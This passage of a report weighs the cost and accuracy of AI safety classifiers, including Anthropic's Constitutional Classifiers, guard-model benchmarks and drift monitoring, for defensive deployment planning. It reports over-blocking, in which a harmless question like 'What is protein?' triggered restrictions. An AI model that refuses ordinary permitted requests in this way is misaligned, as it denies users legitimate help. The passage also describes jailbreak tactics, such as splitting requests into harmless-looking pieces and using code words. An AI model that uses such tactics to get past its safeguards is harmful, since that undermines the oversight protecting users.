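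The figure of 16 false alarms reflects the roughly fivefold increase Leong measured for one classifier on more varied traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* also tests an alarm that adds up evidence from many starting points. It gave false alarms in at most 1% of clean streams, fewer than the simpler alarm. But it detected only 57% to 77% of the changes for the two large classifiers, so a deployer who chose it to use fewer labels would also miss more drift.

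The budget is very different for a large service that handles a million messages a day. The alarm in the simulation would sound falsely about 3,000 times a year, and checking 300 labels each time would take 30,000 hours, unless the service monitored only a sample. Computation would cost $146,000 at the same price per token. Appeals would take about 3,000 hours even if the over-blocking rate were only 0.1%, while reviewing 40 rules would still take 80 hours.

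### What Constitutional Classifiers cost to run

Anthropic has published unusually detailed running costs, all self-reported, for the classifiers that protect its Claude models. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not help with.

The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. It also reports that they added 23.7% to the computation, even though Anthropic had built them from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to limit the increase. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

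*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign in three steps. Attackers had learned to split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. The team therefore replaced the input and output classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation.

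Next, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, and it passed on only about 10% of traffic. Together with newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost to less than a fifth of what it had been. Updating the larger classifier alone cut the cost by a factor of three, so much of the saving did not come from the two-stage design.

Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe that reads the host model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the host model has already done most of the work. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier.

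| Design | Computation, compared with the old design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% more computation for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

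The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the table the old design refused only 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about 32%. Both intermediate designs also refused fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow running, when the final design's refusals did not reach users, so it does not show how users would have reacted.

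The gain in security is uncertain too. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old design's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7 and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This testing took an estimated 1,736 hours, five times as long as the labelling for all 12 of the shop's drift episodes. The percentages for computation don't include that work.

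Over-blocking remains a problem even though computation has become cheaper. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had expected such switches in less than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's filters cover more subjects. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless uses. Even after the drop in false positives, the safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

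### Comparing accuracy and delay

Most deployers will choose an existing classifier instead of designing one. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares specialist classifiers, OpenAI's moderation service and two general models on 7,232 prompts. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, did the work in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, but says its analysis was independent.

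Some models caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, so the best choice depends on which error is worse for the deployer. The main score gives three datasets equal weight, so XSTest's 450 handmade prompts count as much as 5,083 real chatbot prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset in which about 7% of prompts are toxic. A deployer with ordinary customers should give more weight to the ToxicChat results.

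A smaller guard model can catch more harm than a larger one. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 open models on 79,331 samples, and a model with 4 billion parameters caught the most harm, 84%, ahead of models with 12 and 20 billion. A deployer also needs its over-blocking rate to judge whether it is the better choice.

Artificial Analysis calls a guardrail "a tax on every request" because each check adds cost and delay. An input check can run while the host model starts its reply, which hides most of the delay. An output check may have to hold back text that would otherwise stream to the customer. If a reply takes five seconds to write and half a second to check, the customer may see nothing for five and a half seconds. Some designs add much more delay, such as PL-Guard, which more than doubled the time per prompt.

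Artificial Analysis timed each model on 450 prompts, sent one at a time. It ran most of the models on its own powerful processors but reached OpenAI's service over the internet, so the two sets of times are not fully comparable. Requests would also have to queue on a busy server, so a deployer should repeat the test at its own peak traffic.

None of these comparisons measures staff time, so the hours in the shop's budget are not based on any independent survey of deployers' spending. A deployer should replace those hours with figures from its own records after a few months.

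### Cheaper arrangements for a small deployer

The table uses the hours from the worked budget.

| Option | What it saves | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted classifier | Running a server, and up to about 520 hours of repairs and retraining | Access to the classifier's internals, and control over when it changes |
| Open classifier on the shop's own server | Fees per message, and surprises from a supplier's updates | No control, but the shop has to run the server and make every repair |
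| Fewer rules | Two hours of review a year for each rule | The guarantee that each deleted rule provided |
| Narrower product | Up to about 750 hours of labelling and appeals | Some of what customers can do with the assistant |

A hosted classifier saves the full 520 hours only if the supplier's repairs suit the shop's policy. The supplier can retrain the classifier to catch new jailbreaks that affect all its customers, but it probably won't do so just for one shop that has started selling knives. The shop still needs its own audits, and it has to retest its rules whenever the supplier changes the model. The service may also end. OpenRouter has since listed the NVIDIA classifier as unavailable because no provider was serving it.

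The model's weights can still be downloaded, so a deployer could run the classifier itself. If a suitable processor rents for $1 an hour, a year would cost $8,760, 60 times what the shop would pay for the hosted version. Self-hosting would become cheaper only above about 60,000 messages a day, assuming one processor can handle them. A smaller deployer would do it mainly for control, since probes and retraining need access to the model. Either way, the deployer still needs to test the classifier. In its documentation for a model of this type, NVIDIA tells adopters to run additional tests with data from their own use.

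Deleting rules saves little time. If the shop deleted half of its 40 rules, it would save 40 hours a year, but one of the deleted rules might be the refund limit.

Narrowing the product can save far more. If customers choose from buttons such as "Where is my order?" and "Request a refund", the shop has almost no free text to classify. It could keep a free-text box for questions about products and send everything else through the buttons. For a business of this size, a hosted classifier, a few rules on payments and a narrow assistant are probably the best combination.

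### How much work automation could remove

Some developers expect better models and automatic repairs to take over most of this work. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides some support. After each reply, Anthropic's system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involved harm. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and the team expects the assessments to improve with each new model. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

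People still have to review the flags. Suppose 5,000 of a service's million daily conversations are harmful, and the same rates apply. The method would flag 3,900 harmful conversations and 9,950 harmless ones. It gives each flag a priority, which helps reviewers decide where to start. The published rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both systems miss. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that the system does not block anything, so Anthropic still needs its other safeguards.

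Other methods reduce the need for retraining. *LiSA* (2026) adapts a fixed guardrail using occasional user reports, on the grounds that repeated training is often impractical. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes software that chooses between recalibration, collecting more labels, rollback and retraining. It uses labelled examples to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate, which becomes more precise with more labels. If this limit exceeds what the deployer accepts, the software switches to a safer mode, such as handing cases to a person. The method determines when to collect labels, but it still needs them to certify that the system is safe.

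The shop's budget gives a rough idea of the possible saving. If a judge model does all the labelling and people check one label in ten, labelling takes 50 hours instead of 598. If automatic repair also halves the time for rule reviews and policy changes, the total falls 55%, from 1,159 hours to 523. The remaining hours go mostly to appeals, retraining, testing and incidents.

Even this saving depends on how accurate the judge model is. If the model disagreed with people as often as the one that labelled Sandoval and Topcu's data, the shop would have more disputed labels than harmful messages, so checking one label in ten might not be enough to measure missed harm. Automatic rule repair, as in Amazon's workflow and SCOPE, also depends on correct labels.

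Stronger models also create new work, because each new host model needs its own probe. The probe that let Anthropic's guardrail use so little compute was built for Claude Sonnet 4.5.
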